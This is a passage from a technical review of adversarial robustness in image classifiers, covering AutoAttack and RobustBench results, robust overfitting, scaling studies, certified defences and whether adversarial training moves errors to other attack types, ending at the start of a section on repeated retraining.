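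Networks trained with multi-step attacks give different results on this test from the 2017 network trained with one-step attacks. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that attackers without access to the strongest ImageNet defence in the study succeeded at most 12.5% of the time, even when they prepared the attack on another robust network. Transferred attacks therefore did not reveal many hidden errors, though a low success rate can also mean that attacks prepared on the substitute network were poorly suited to the defended one.

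Claims of robustness still need to be tested with adaptive attacks. The Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence combined predictions from several noisy, resized copies of an image and from several layers of the network. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) traced much of the defence's apparent robustness to gradient masking and reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 62% to 11%. An earlier version of that critique made the defence look weaker than it was, because a bug made the changes to the images ten times larger than the ball allowed.

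### A standard test

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, reduces the number of choices an evaluator can get wrong. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks:

- a version of PGD that raises the usual training loss and sets its own step size;
- the same search with a different loss, aimed at particular wrong labels;
- FAB, which looks for the nearest point where the answer changes;
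- Square, which changes square patches at random, keeps the changes that help, and uses no gradients.

The second loss compares the network's scores for different labels and doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by the same number. This helps because a very confident network can have almost no usable gradient under the ordinary loss. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The choice of attack can change measured robustness a lot. In the 2025 comparison of one-step methods, one network scored 51.3% under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

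RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank published networks. Its maintainers value adaptive attacks but consider them too slow and too specific to each defence for a common ranking. Instead, they restrict which kinds of defence may enter, to exclude those that only block gradient-based attacks. They also replace the AutoAttack score if a stronger evaluation gives a lower one. For four leading networks from October 2020, stronger evaluations lowered the score by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. This is good evidence that AutoAttack comes close to the best known attacks on ordinary adversarially trained networks.

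### From 44% to 75%

The next table tracks CIFAR-10 accuracy under changes of at most 8 per pixel. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) set a record of 73.71%, and *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 75.28%.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | PGD training |
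| 2019 | 59.53% | Extra unlabelled images |
| 2020 | 65.87% | Extra images and a larger network |
| 2023 | 70.69% | Tens of millions of synthetic images |
| 2024 | 73.71% | More synthetic images, better matched to network size |
| 2024 | 75.28% | A filter added after training |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench networks with ordinary classifiers and reports that, in July 2026, the best listed network still classified only 75.28% of test images correctly under AutoAttack. An undefended network scores 0.00% on the same test. Adversarial training has therefore removed the errors that AutoAttack can find near about three quarters of the test images. The best network classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, so AutoAttack can still find an error near about one in five of the images it normally gets right.

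The last step in the table is less certain than the others. Amini's team started from the finished 73.71% network and inserted a filter before each activation function, which passes a signal to the next layer. The filter replaces values close to their average with the average itself. The team reasoned that small variations around the average carry little useful information but give an attacker something to exploit. The filter also passes no gradient for the values it replaces, which is a well-known cause of masking. AutoAttack gives some protection against a false result because one of its attacks, Square, does not need gradients. But the extra 1.57 points still depend more on the quality of the attack than the other steps do.

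Recent gains on ImageNet have been larger. The benchmark allows changes of at most 4 per pixel, and the one-step network of 2016 classified only 7.5% of images correctly under the stronger iterative attack at that size. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 47.6% under AutoAttack. MeanSparse raised the best RobustBench score from 59.56% to 62.12% in 2024. Wang, Li and colleagues reached 71.0% in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), although RobustBench does not list their network.

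Their network had a billion parameters and trained on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on small images with a one-step attack, then finished with full-sized images and three-step PGD. In a smaller experiment, using three steps in the final stage gave 52.5% accuracy under PGD, and using one step gave 50.6%. The number of steps in the long first stage hardly mattered, so most of the training can use a one-step attack if a stronger one follows.

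Adversarial training also creates errors, including some on images that no attacker has altered. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The average gap on ImageNet was 8.5 points, and only two robust networks across all the datasets did better than their counterparts. Many of the CIFAR comparisons used a related design because no exact match was available, but the gap on CIFAR-10 was similar when the designs did match. The most robust CIFAR-10 network is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier on unaltered images, but more than 75 points more accurate than an undefended one under attack. Measured by the number of test images, the training removes far more errors than it creates, but someone who never faces an attacker gets only the added errors.

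### Overfitting and the need for more data

A network can be robust on its training images and still fail on new ones. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that this happens routinely in training with PGD. Robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps improving. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Unlike in catastrophic overfitting, the network withstands PGD on the training images.

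Stopping training near the peak recovers much of the loss. With early stopping, ordinary PGD training reached 53.42% in the early RobustBench table, slightly above the 53.08% of TRADES. TRADES is a more elaborate method that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability inside the ball. The PGD network was wider than the TRADES network, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that some apparent progress in training methods came from avoiding overfitting.

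Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed why robustness may need more examples in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). They considered two classes of points in d dimensions, centred on +θ and −θ, with noise of standard deviation σ on each coordinate. For simplicity, let every coordinate of θ equal 1. A simple learner can estimate θ by flipping the sign of the examples from the negative class and averaging all n examples, then use the estimate as the weights of a linear classifier.

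Each weight is 1 plus an error of typical size σ/√n. These errors largely cancel when the classifier adds up the coordinates of an ordinary point, leaving a typical score of about d in favour of the right class. An attacker who may change each coordinate by ε can align every change with the sign of its weight, so the errors no longer cancel. When the errors are larger than 1, the attack shifts the score by roughly

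ε × d × σ/√n

This shift stays below d only if n exceeds about ε²σ². Schmidt and colleagues let the noise σ grow in proportion to the fourth root of d. One example can then give good ordinary accuracy, while the number needed for robustness grows roughly with √d. They proved that no learning algorithm can avoid this growth, apart from a logarithmic factor. The result is exact only for this artificial problem.

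Extra training data also improves robustness in experiments on real images. In the early RobustBench table, two networks with the same WideResNet-70-16 design scored 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with it. Some of the errors that remain after adversarial training are therefore due to a shortage of examples, as Christiano expected.

### How far more data and computing power can go

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on the size of the network and the dataset. They trained eight network sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images from generators of different quality. They then fitted formulas for the loss, one of which has the form

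loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term falls as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. In this formula, B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, because images that look less like real CIFAR-10 photographs are less useful for training.

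With good synthetic images, the best use of extra computing power was to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase would make each about ten times larger. By this measure, the previous record holder was too large for its dataset. It had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%, while a network with 79 million parameters scored 71.59% with the same computing power. The 73.71% record came from a larger network trained on 500 million samples. Some of the slowdown that Carlini described after 2020 was therefore due to inefficient training.

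The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and perfect synthetic images. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. The record network used a little over 10²¹ operations. The prediction extends the fitted curves by almost nine orders of magnitude, so both the ceiling and the amount of computation are imprecise. The prediction supports Christiano's guess that larger networks and more data help, but at this rate they would not be a practical way to reach human performance. The later rise to 75.28% came from the MeanSparse filter, with no further training.

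To find out why accuracy might level off at 90%, Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, classified them. The people's accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the formulas predict.

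The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images "invalid", meaning they no longer clearly showed the object in their label. One picture labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse after the attack. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named the right class, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network.

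Such images do not count as adversarial examples. Counting only the valid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. More than a quarter of its apparent errors may therefore come from the test's assumption that the label stays the same throughout the ball. The trial was small, and all three people belonged to the research team, so this share is uncertain. The attack also targeted only one network, which was very robust. Earlier work found that images made to fool robust networks are more likely to fool people, so other tests may have a different number of invalid images.

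### From failed attacks to proof

Certified defences can prove that a ball around an input contains no errors, though the balls are usually smaller and the network less accurate. Randomised smoothing is among the few certification methods that work for large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the method's exact guarantee for the L2 norm.

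The method builds a new classifier from an existing one. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, records the existing classifier's answer, and repeats this many times. The new classifier returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p, which must be above one half, then no change with an L2 size smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

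The formula comes from a worst case. Moving an image by a distance r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. Among all classifiers that give the answer with probability p before the shift, the one that loses the most has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, the probability falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This equals one half when r = σΦ⁻¹(p). At any smaller distance, the original answer still has a majority, no matter how complicated the network is or how clever the attacker is.

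Nobody knows p exactly, so the algorithm samples many noisy copies of the image and uses a lower bound on p that holds with high confidence, such as 99.9%. Adding more noise increases σ but also makes the image harder to recognise, which can reduce p. With 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, R cannot exceed about 3.8σ even if the network classifies every sample the same way, so certifying a large ball requires heavy noise.

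Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the answer is correct and provably stable up to a stated distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% on ImageNet for changes with an L2 norm below 0.5. In 2022, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by using an image generator to remove the method's added noise before classification. A better attack cannot lower either figure, apart from a small chance of error in the sampling.

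The 71% happens to match the best AutoAttack score on ImageNet, but it applies to a much smaller set of changes. If every pixel value in a 224 by 224 image changes by the same amount, an L2 limit of 0.5 allows a change of only about a third of one brightness level, while the AutoAttack test allows four levels. The certificate also covers larger changes to a few pixels, but it does not cover most of the changes allowed in the AutoAttack test.

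## Outside the region trained on: other attacks and the opposite error

Outside the region trained on, adversarial training has made some networks more robust, made others less robust, and left others about the same. A small constructed example shows how the training can work as intended and still make a classifier more vulnerable to an attack it did not train on.

### Two ways to weigh the same evidence

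Suppose every input has 101 features and belongs to one of two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The first feature equals the label, and each of the other 100 equals 0.05 times the label. There is no noise, so the first feature alone is enough to classify every input, and so are the other 100 together. A linear classifier predicts the class from the sign of a weighted sum of the features.

If every weight is 1, the total for a positive input is 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6, and an attacker has to bring it down to zero. An L∞ attacker is limited only by the largest change to any one feature, so lowering all 101 features by 6/101, or about 0.059, is enough. An L1 attacker is limited by the sum of the changes, which must be 6 however many features they are spread over.

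If the first feature has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, the total is 1 and only the first feature matters, so either attacker has to move that feature by 1.

| Classifier | L∞ distance to the boundary | L1 distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.059 | 6 |
| First feature only | 1 | 1 |

Training for L∞ robustness favours the second classifier, because no linear classifier has a larger L∞ distance on these data. Switching to it multiplies the L∞ distance by about 17 and divides the L1 distance by six. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 cannot fool the first classifier on any input but fools the second on every input, so these errors have moved in the strict sense. An L1 attacker with a budget of 0.5 fools neither, so whether errors move depends on the budget as well as the norm.

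The two distances follow from a general rule. For a classifier with total s and weights w₁, …, wₙ,

L∞ distance = |s| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

L1 distance = |s| / (largest |wᵢ|)

The norm that measures the attack is dual to the norm that measures the weights. Lp and Lq are dual when 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L∞ pairs with L1, and L2 pairs with itself. A long L∞ distance requires a small sum of absolute weights, which favours relying on a few strong features. A long L1 distance requires that no single weight is large, which favours spreading the evidence over many features.

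Compromises do badly in this example. Giving each weak feature a weight of 0.1 raises the L1 distance only from 1 to 1.5, while the L∞ distance falls from 1 to 0.14. But the conflict depends on the data as well as the norms. If all 101 features had class means of ±1, equal weights would give an L∞ distance of 1 and an L1 distance of 101, so there would be no trade-off between them.

### A trade-off that no classifier can escape

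*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved that every classifier, including non-linear ones, faces a trade-off on a noisy version of this task. The strong feature equals the correct label, +1 or −1, with some fixed probability. Each of the d weak features has a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1, where η shrinks as 1/√d. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each is nearly useless alone, but the sign of their sum matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

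An L∞ attacker who may change each feature by 2η can make the weak features of a positive input look exactly like those of a negative one. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can instead reverse the strong feature. A positive input after the L∞ attack and a negative input after the L1 attack then both have a strong feature typical of the positive class and weak features typical of the negative class. They follow the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. A classifier that answers "positive" on 90% of such inputs is right on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The same argument applies with the classes exchanged. The accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to 100%, and their average cannot exceed 50%, the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

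Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for L∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts. They model a small rotation or shift as moving the strong feature to one of N positions among the weak ones. A classifier can ignore all N positions, but then it depends on the weak features, which the L∞ attacker can reverse. The average error is at least one half minus a term that shrinks as 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

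These proofs show that the data can force errors to move, but not that photographs do so. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their distributions are much simpler than real data. The attackers' budgets in the proofs are also just large enough to reverse a whole group of features.

### Digits and photographs before and after training

A shift or a rotation is a small change to a person but a large one in L∞. Moving a white stroke on a black background by one pixel changes pixels at its edge from 0 to 1, far more than the 0.3 that MNIST attacks usually allow. In the form given in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021), the attack moves the pixel at position (u, v) to

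u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

An attacker who rotates and shifts an image chooses only three numbers, the angle θ and the shifts δu and δv. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) found that such changes fool leading image classifiers, and that training on rotated and shifted images gives relatively little protection unless the training seeks out the worst cases. Gradient-based attacks don't reliably find those cases, but with only three numbers, an evaluator can try a full grid of values.

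Tramèr and Boneh used such a grid, with angles up to 30 degrees and shifts up to three pixels, as well as attacks in several norms. The table compares their results for ordinary networks and networks trained on L∞ attacks, using 1,000 test images for each figure. The CIFAR-10 figures for rotations are calculated from averages in the paper.

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary network | L∞-trained network |
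|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ up to 0.3 (trained on) | 0.0% | 91.1% |
| MNIST, L1 up to 10 | 12.4% | 12.1% |
| MNIST, L2 up to 2 | 8.5% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ up to 4 out of 255 (trained on) | 0.0% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L1 up to 2,000 out of 255 | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rotations and shifts | 5.9% | about 9% |

Training mostly left errors outside the ball in place. The 0.3-point gap on MNIST is three images. On CIFAR-10, training removed some L1 errors without searching for them. There is no sign that L∞ training made these networks more vulnerable to rotations, although Tramèr and Boneh report that Engstrom and colleagues had found this effect in some cases. The ordinary networks were already so weak that the totals could not have fallen much.

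Networks trained on other norms changed more. On CIFAR-10, training on L1 attacks raised accuracy under L∞ attacks from 0.0% to 53.4%. On MNIST, training on L1 attacks raised accuracy under L2 attacks from 8.5% to 50.6%, and training on L2 attacks raised accuracy under L1 attacks from 12.4% to 68.0%. Neither MNIST network resisted L∞ attacks, with accuracies of 0.0% and 0.4%. Protection can thus carry over in only one direction. The large gains contradict the claim that every error removed by training comes back elsewhere. They are also larger than we would expect from the whack-a-mole argument that errors outside the ball stay where they were.

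According to Tramèr and Boneh, an earlier ImageNet study by Kang and colleagues found that networks trained on one type of change were not robust to others. That finding is compatible with partial gains of this kind, because a network that goes from 0% to 16% is still not robust.

### How the choice of attack can reverse the verdict

The MNIST result for L1 attacks combines several searches and counts an image as correct only if all of them fail. Two of these searches lead to opposite conclusions when considered separately. SLIDE, which Tramèr and Boneh designed for the L1 norm, follows gradients, while the Pointwise Attack uses only the network's answers.

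| L1 attack on MNIST | Ordinary network | L∞-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| SLIDE | 13.0% | 66.9% |
| Pointwise Attack | 72.1% | 15.0% |
| All L1 attacks combined | 12.4% | 12.1% |

Training appears to have removed most of the errors when the networks are tested only with SLIDE, and to have created many when they are tested only with the Pointwise Attack. The combined figure shows that each network misclassifies a slightly altered version of nearly nine images in ten, but that different attacks find these errors. The ordinary network's accuracy under the Pointwise Attack was 72.1% because the attack missed errors that were already there, so the fall to 15.0% after training is not evidence that errors moved.

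Tramèr and Boneh traced the change to the network's first layer, which had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold of about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with value 0, so an L∞ attacker who may add only 0.3 cannot bring them above the threshold. An L1 attacker with a budget of 10 can turn ten black pixels fully white, but the gradient doesn't show which ten to choose, because raising a pixel from 0 to 0.1 has almost no effect. The thresholding was a simple defense against the one attack used in training, and it hid the network's remaining errors from gradient searches in the other norms.

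### Blind spots

An attacker can also keep the same limit on perturbation size but start from a different image. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, slightly changed the contrast and brightness of test images before attacking them, by multiplying each pixel value (on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5) by a number close to 1 and adding a small number. The altered images still looked like clear digits, and the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues still classified about 98% of them correctly. But L∞ attacks succeeded on most of the altered images, compared with 9.7% of the originals.

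Zhang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the training data. Adversarial training protects balls around training images, and test images far from any training image get less protection. They measured distance using a network's internal representation of the images and found that attacks succeeded more often on more distant test images. They estimate that about half the CIFAR-10 test images are already in such blind spots, which would help explain why extra training images improved robustness inside the ball.

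For MNIST, the threshold that Tramèr and Boneh found in the same network suggests a simpler explanation. Reducing the contrast turns the black background slightly grey, so an attack can push the background past 0.3. The next table converts the settings to a scale from 0 to 1 and uses the stricter of the paper's two limits, which shrinks the ball in proportion to the contrast.

| α and β | Background before attack | Largest allowed change | Highest background value | Attack success |
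|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0 (original) | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 0.9 and 0 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
| 0.7 and 0 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.9 and 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.50% |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 0.7 and 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

The attack's success rate rises steadily the further the attacker can push the background past the threshold, even where the allowed change gets smaller. Overall distance from the training data predicts success much less well, since Zhang and colleagues found that their measure of it barely distinguishes the altered images from the originals. But the threshold cannot explain every case, because they saw similar jumps on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, and in networks trained with certified defences. The attack's success rate against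 one such network rose from 2.15% to 80.7% on MNIST after a slight change of contrast and brightness.

The paper has no ordinary network for comparison, so it does not directly test whether adversarial training created these errors. But Tramèr and Boneh's ordinary MNIST network already failed on every original image at ε = 0.3, and a greyer background is unlikely to have made such a network robust. These errors very probably existed before adversarial training, which removed errors around black-and-white digits but not elsewhere.

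### Fine grain and fog

Networks can also be compared by how they handle natural disturbances. An image can be broken down into wave patterns, as a sound can into tones. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the picture, like fog, while high-frequency patterns change from one pixel to the next, like grain. Researchers can find which frequencies a network depends on by adding one pattern at a time to the test images and recording the error rate.

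*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) summarises earlier tests of this kind, which found that ordinary networks were sensitive to all but the low frequencies, while adversarially trained networks were sensitive to the low ones. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise reports that, on CIFAR-10, one form of adversarial training led to fewer errors from high-frequency patterns than ordinary training did, but more from low-frequency patterns.

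Here errors have moved, because the network handles the same disturbance worse after adversarial training than before. The patterns are fixed rather than chosen by an attacker, so the comparison measures typical damage, not the worst case. Part of the decline may also come from the trained network's lower accuracy on unaltered images. The decline seems avoidable, since the wavelet paper's own version of adversarial training did well at both ends of the scale.

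A likely cause is that natural images carry most of their content in low frequencies. A network can learn to ignore fine grain and lose little information, but ignoring gradual changes across the image would discard much of the picture. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports an attempt to prepare a network for fog by training it on images with added noise that had the same frequency statistics as fog. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency patterns, yet its accuracy on foggy images fell.

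### When the answer ought to change

All the errors so far occur when a network changes its answer although the picture still shows the same thing. The opposite error, called an invariance error, is to keep the answer when the picture now shows something else. Adversarial training can cause this error directly if the ball is too large.

Suppose an input has a single feature, with positive values belonging to class A and negative values to class B. If a training example lies at +3 and the ball around it has a radius of 5, adversarial training teaches the network to answer A everywhere from −2 to +8, even though values between −2 and 0 belong to B. A network that classified those values correctly before training would now get them wrong. The usual attacks would not reveal this error, because they search for points where the network's answer differs from the training example's label, and here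 the network wrongly gives that same label.

Suppose someone turns a handwritten 3 into an 8 by adding faint grey strokes at a brightness of 0.25. A person could see the 8, but the strokes would fall below the MNIST network's threshold, so the filters that respond strongly to a normal stroke would not respond to them. The network would probably still classify the image as a 3, and a robustness test would count that as a success.

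For CIFAR-10, the 727 invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues identified suggest that the standard ball is already too large for some pictures. A network could reach a perfect robustness score only by giving all of these images their original labels, so it should not score 100%. The images came from a search for changes that alter the network's answer, so they can't be used to measure how often robust networks make invariance errors. Measuring that would require searching the ball for images that people label differently while the network's answer stays the same.

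Training on a smaller ball reduces the danger but covers fewer ordinary adversarial examples. Some pictures need a smaller change than others before they truly belong to a different class, so no single radius suits them all.

### Training on several attacks at once

If training on one ball leaves errors elsewhere, an obvious response is to train on several types of attack. Tramèr and Boneh tried this in two ways. In the first, they attacked each training image with every permitted type and trained on all the results. In the second, they trained only on the result with the highest loss. The second method usually did slightly better against an attacker who picks the worst type for each image.

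The next table gives its accuracy against that attacker. The second column gives the highest accuracy a single network could reach if it matched separate networks, each trained on one attack.

| Attacks | Limit set by separate networks | One network trained on all | Same network, blended attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotations | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
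| MNIST, L∞ and rotations | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| MNIST, L∞, L1 and L2 | 71.8% | 52.4% | not tested |

An ordinary network scores 0.0% in every row. Training on several attacks therefore removed many errors of different kinds from the same network, with a loss of five to eight points in the first three rows. This trade-off is far milder than the theorem's, in which robustness to one attack rules out robustness to the other.

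The blended attacks in the last column use part of each budget, for example a 15-degree rotation with half the usual pixel noise. Blending two norm-bounded attacks gains nothing against a linear classifier. If one attack at full strength shifts the score by A and the other by B, half of each shifts it by (A + B)/2, which is never more than the larger of the two. Rotations do not add up in this way, and blending them with pixel noise lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by another 21 points, so a list of individual attacks can leave out stronger combinations of them.

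The last row shows gradient masking again. The network learned a threshold to resist the L∞ attacks, and the same threshold kept the gradient searches used in training from finding its L1 and L2 errors. The CIFAR-10 evidence inside the ball suggests that PGD with random starts makes masking difficult, but masking still occurred in this MNIST network. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on attacks that do not use gradients, which would be much slower.

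Another approach replaces the list with a single, broader measure. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed perceptual adversarial training, which limits the attacker by a distance called LPIPS. LPIPS compares images through the internal responses of a neural network and tracks human judgements of similarity better than the usual norms do. A shift or a change of colour can be small by this measure even when it is large in L∞, so the limit allows many kinds of change.

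### One hundred and eighty attacks

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks under nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The defences included perceptual training and several methods that train on more than one norm. None of the networks had been trained on every type of attack in the test.

Raw accuracy would be an unfair measure, because some of the 180 attacks are too strong for any known defence. The benchmark therefore divides a network's accuracy on each attack by that of a small network trained on exactly that attack, and multiplies by 100. If the small network scores 60% and the tested network 30%, the ratio is 50. Averaged over all attacks, the best network reached 67.76. On its worst attack, the best network reached only 3.30, and perceptual training as Laidlaw and colleagues designed it reached 3.04. *Position* (Dai,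 Xiang and colleagues, 2024) later describes the 3.30 as the best method's robustness on its worst attack, which could be mistaken for an accuracy. It is a ratio, and means that the network had about one thirtieth of the accuracy of the small network trained on that attack. All 16 networks did worse than random guessing on their worst attack.

The average scores are more encouraging. A network trained only on L2 attacks, with a million synthetic images, came second with 65.44, ahead of a network trained on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together without extra data, which scored 63.54. Training well on one kind of attack can therefore provide much of a network's protection against attacks it has never seen.

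As perceptual training went on, the average ratio rose but the worst-case ratio fell. The decline came entirely from elastic attacks, which warp the image as if it were printed on rubber. Against each of the other types, even the worst-case ratio improved. The network therefore became more vulnerable to elastic attacks and less vulnerable to the rest than it had been earlier in the same training, but this does not show that the final network was worse than an ordinary one.

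Increasing scale also had different effects than it does inside the ball. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average ratio but left the worst case about the same. Two larger network designs had lower ratios than two smaller ones, which Dai and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the attacks seen in training. These results give no evidence that Christiano's guess about bigger networks and more data holds for attacks not used in training.

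### Learning new attacks one after another

In practice, a developer would learn of new attacks over time and update the network after each one. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They trained a network on L2 attacks, then briefly retrained it on StAdv (which shifts pixels by small amounts), L∞ changes of up to 8, and ReColor (which alters colours), in that order. The table gives accuracy when they trained only on the newest attack at each stage.

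| Latest attack trained on | L2 | StAdv | L∞ | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% |
| StAdv | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% |
| L∞ | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
| ReColor | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% |

The first row again shows protection carrying over, this time from L2 training to the L∞ attack. An undefended network scores 0.00% under that attack, and training on L2 alone raises the score to 28.4%. The attack reaches well outside the region trained on, since changing every value by 8 out of 255 produces an L2 change of about 1.7, more than three times the limit of 0.5 used in training.

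The second and third rows seem to show vulnerability moving from one kind of attack to another. Training on StAdv undid much of the protection against L2 and L∞ attacks, and training on L∞ then undid most of the protection against StAdv. The errors that returned were mostly ones that earlier training had removed, rather than weaknesses an ordinary network never had. Even when its resistance to L∞ attacks was lowest, the network resisted them better than an undefended one.

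Keeping some of the old attacks in training is a simple remedy for this kind of forgetting. When every stage trained on the worst of all the attacks known so far, the final network scored 66.2%, 57.5%, 37.8% and 69.3% on the four attacks. When an attacker could choose the worst of the four for each image, the network still classified 36.0% correctly, compared with 1.2% after the first stage. Repeated training therefore removed some errors on these four attacks rather than only moving them from one attack to another.

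Dai and colleagues also added a penalty for large changes in the network's output scores under attack. They reasoned that if neither of two attacks can change the scores much, the loss under each must stay close to the loss on the unaltered image, so the two losses must be close to each other. With this penalty and training on L2 attacks alone, accuracy under StAdv rose from 2.1% to 48.2%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than two points. However, the penalty limits score changes only under the known attack, so an unseen attack could still change the scores a lot. The StAdv and ReColor results also depend on a 20-step gradient search, so they are less certain than results from AutoAttack.

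Results against a longer list of twelve attack types are less encouraging. A network trained on L∞ attacks averaged 48.7% accuracy across the twelve, but classified only 1.3% of images correctly under all of them. The best penalty, based on random noise, raised this to 8.4%. It raised accuracy under StAdv from 6.3% to 42.3%, but lowered it from 51.0% to 40.6% under the L∞ attack used in training and from 85.5% to 78.0% on unaltered images. *Position* concludes that one model is unlikely to withstand all present and future attacks, and recommends judging defences partly by how quickly they can be updated.

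### Which errors moved

By the before-and-after test, adversarial training left in place the blind spots and most of the L1, L2 and rotation errors in L∞-trained networks. Nothing in training required the networks to correct these errors, and they were about as vulnerable before. The low-frequency errors do count as moved vulnerabilities. So would invariance errors caused by too large a perturbation ball, because the requirement to keep the old label creates them. The forgetting in continual training and the elastic attacks are harder to classify, because the network got worse only compared with an earlier stage of adversarial training.

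Errors seem to move when the new training rewards the network for ignoring something it needs to classify other inputs, such as many weak features or slow changes of brightness. When two attacks exploit the same fragile features, training on one can protect against both. The result therefore depends on the pair of attacks and on the data, and none of these experiments shows a fixed total of vulnerability. But an attacker needs only one type of change that the training missed, and in the tests with the most attacks, at least one still succeeded on almost every image.

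## Repeated rounds of attack and retraining: the Go experiments

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on four attacks, one after another, but they had chosen the attacks in advance. A real attacker would study each retrained network and look for attacks that still worked. Christiano expected repeated retraining to converge, which would mean that such an attacker eventually runs out of new attacks. Testing this takes several rounds in which both the attack and the defence adapt.

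### Fifteen networks and their fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran an early retraining trial with what they called fooling images, which are unrecognisable to a person but which a network labels with near certainty. These images don't start from a real photograph, so no limit on perturbation size applies to them. An evolutionary algorithm produced them by randomly changing a population of images and keeping those that the network scored highest for some class. The images in the retraining trial came from a pattern generator that favours symmetry and repetition.

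Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to the training data as an extra class, trained a new network, and evolved new images against it. On MNIST, they repeated this until they had fifteen networks, adding 6,000 fooling images in the first round and 1,000 in each later round. By then, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence in newly evolved images was 99.99% for the first network and 99.15% for the fifteenth. It fell to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but both times it was back above 97% for the next network.

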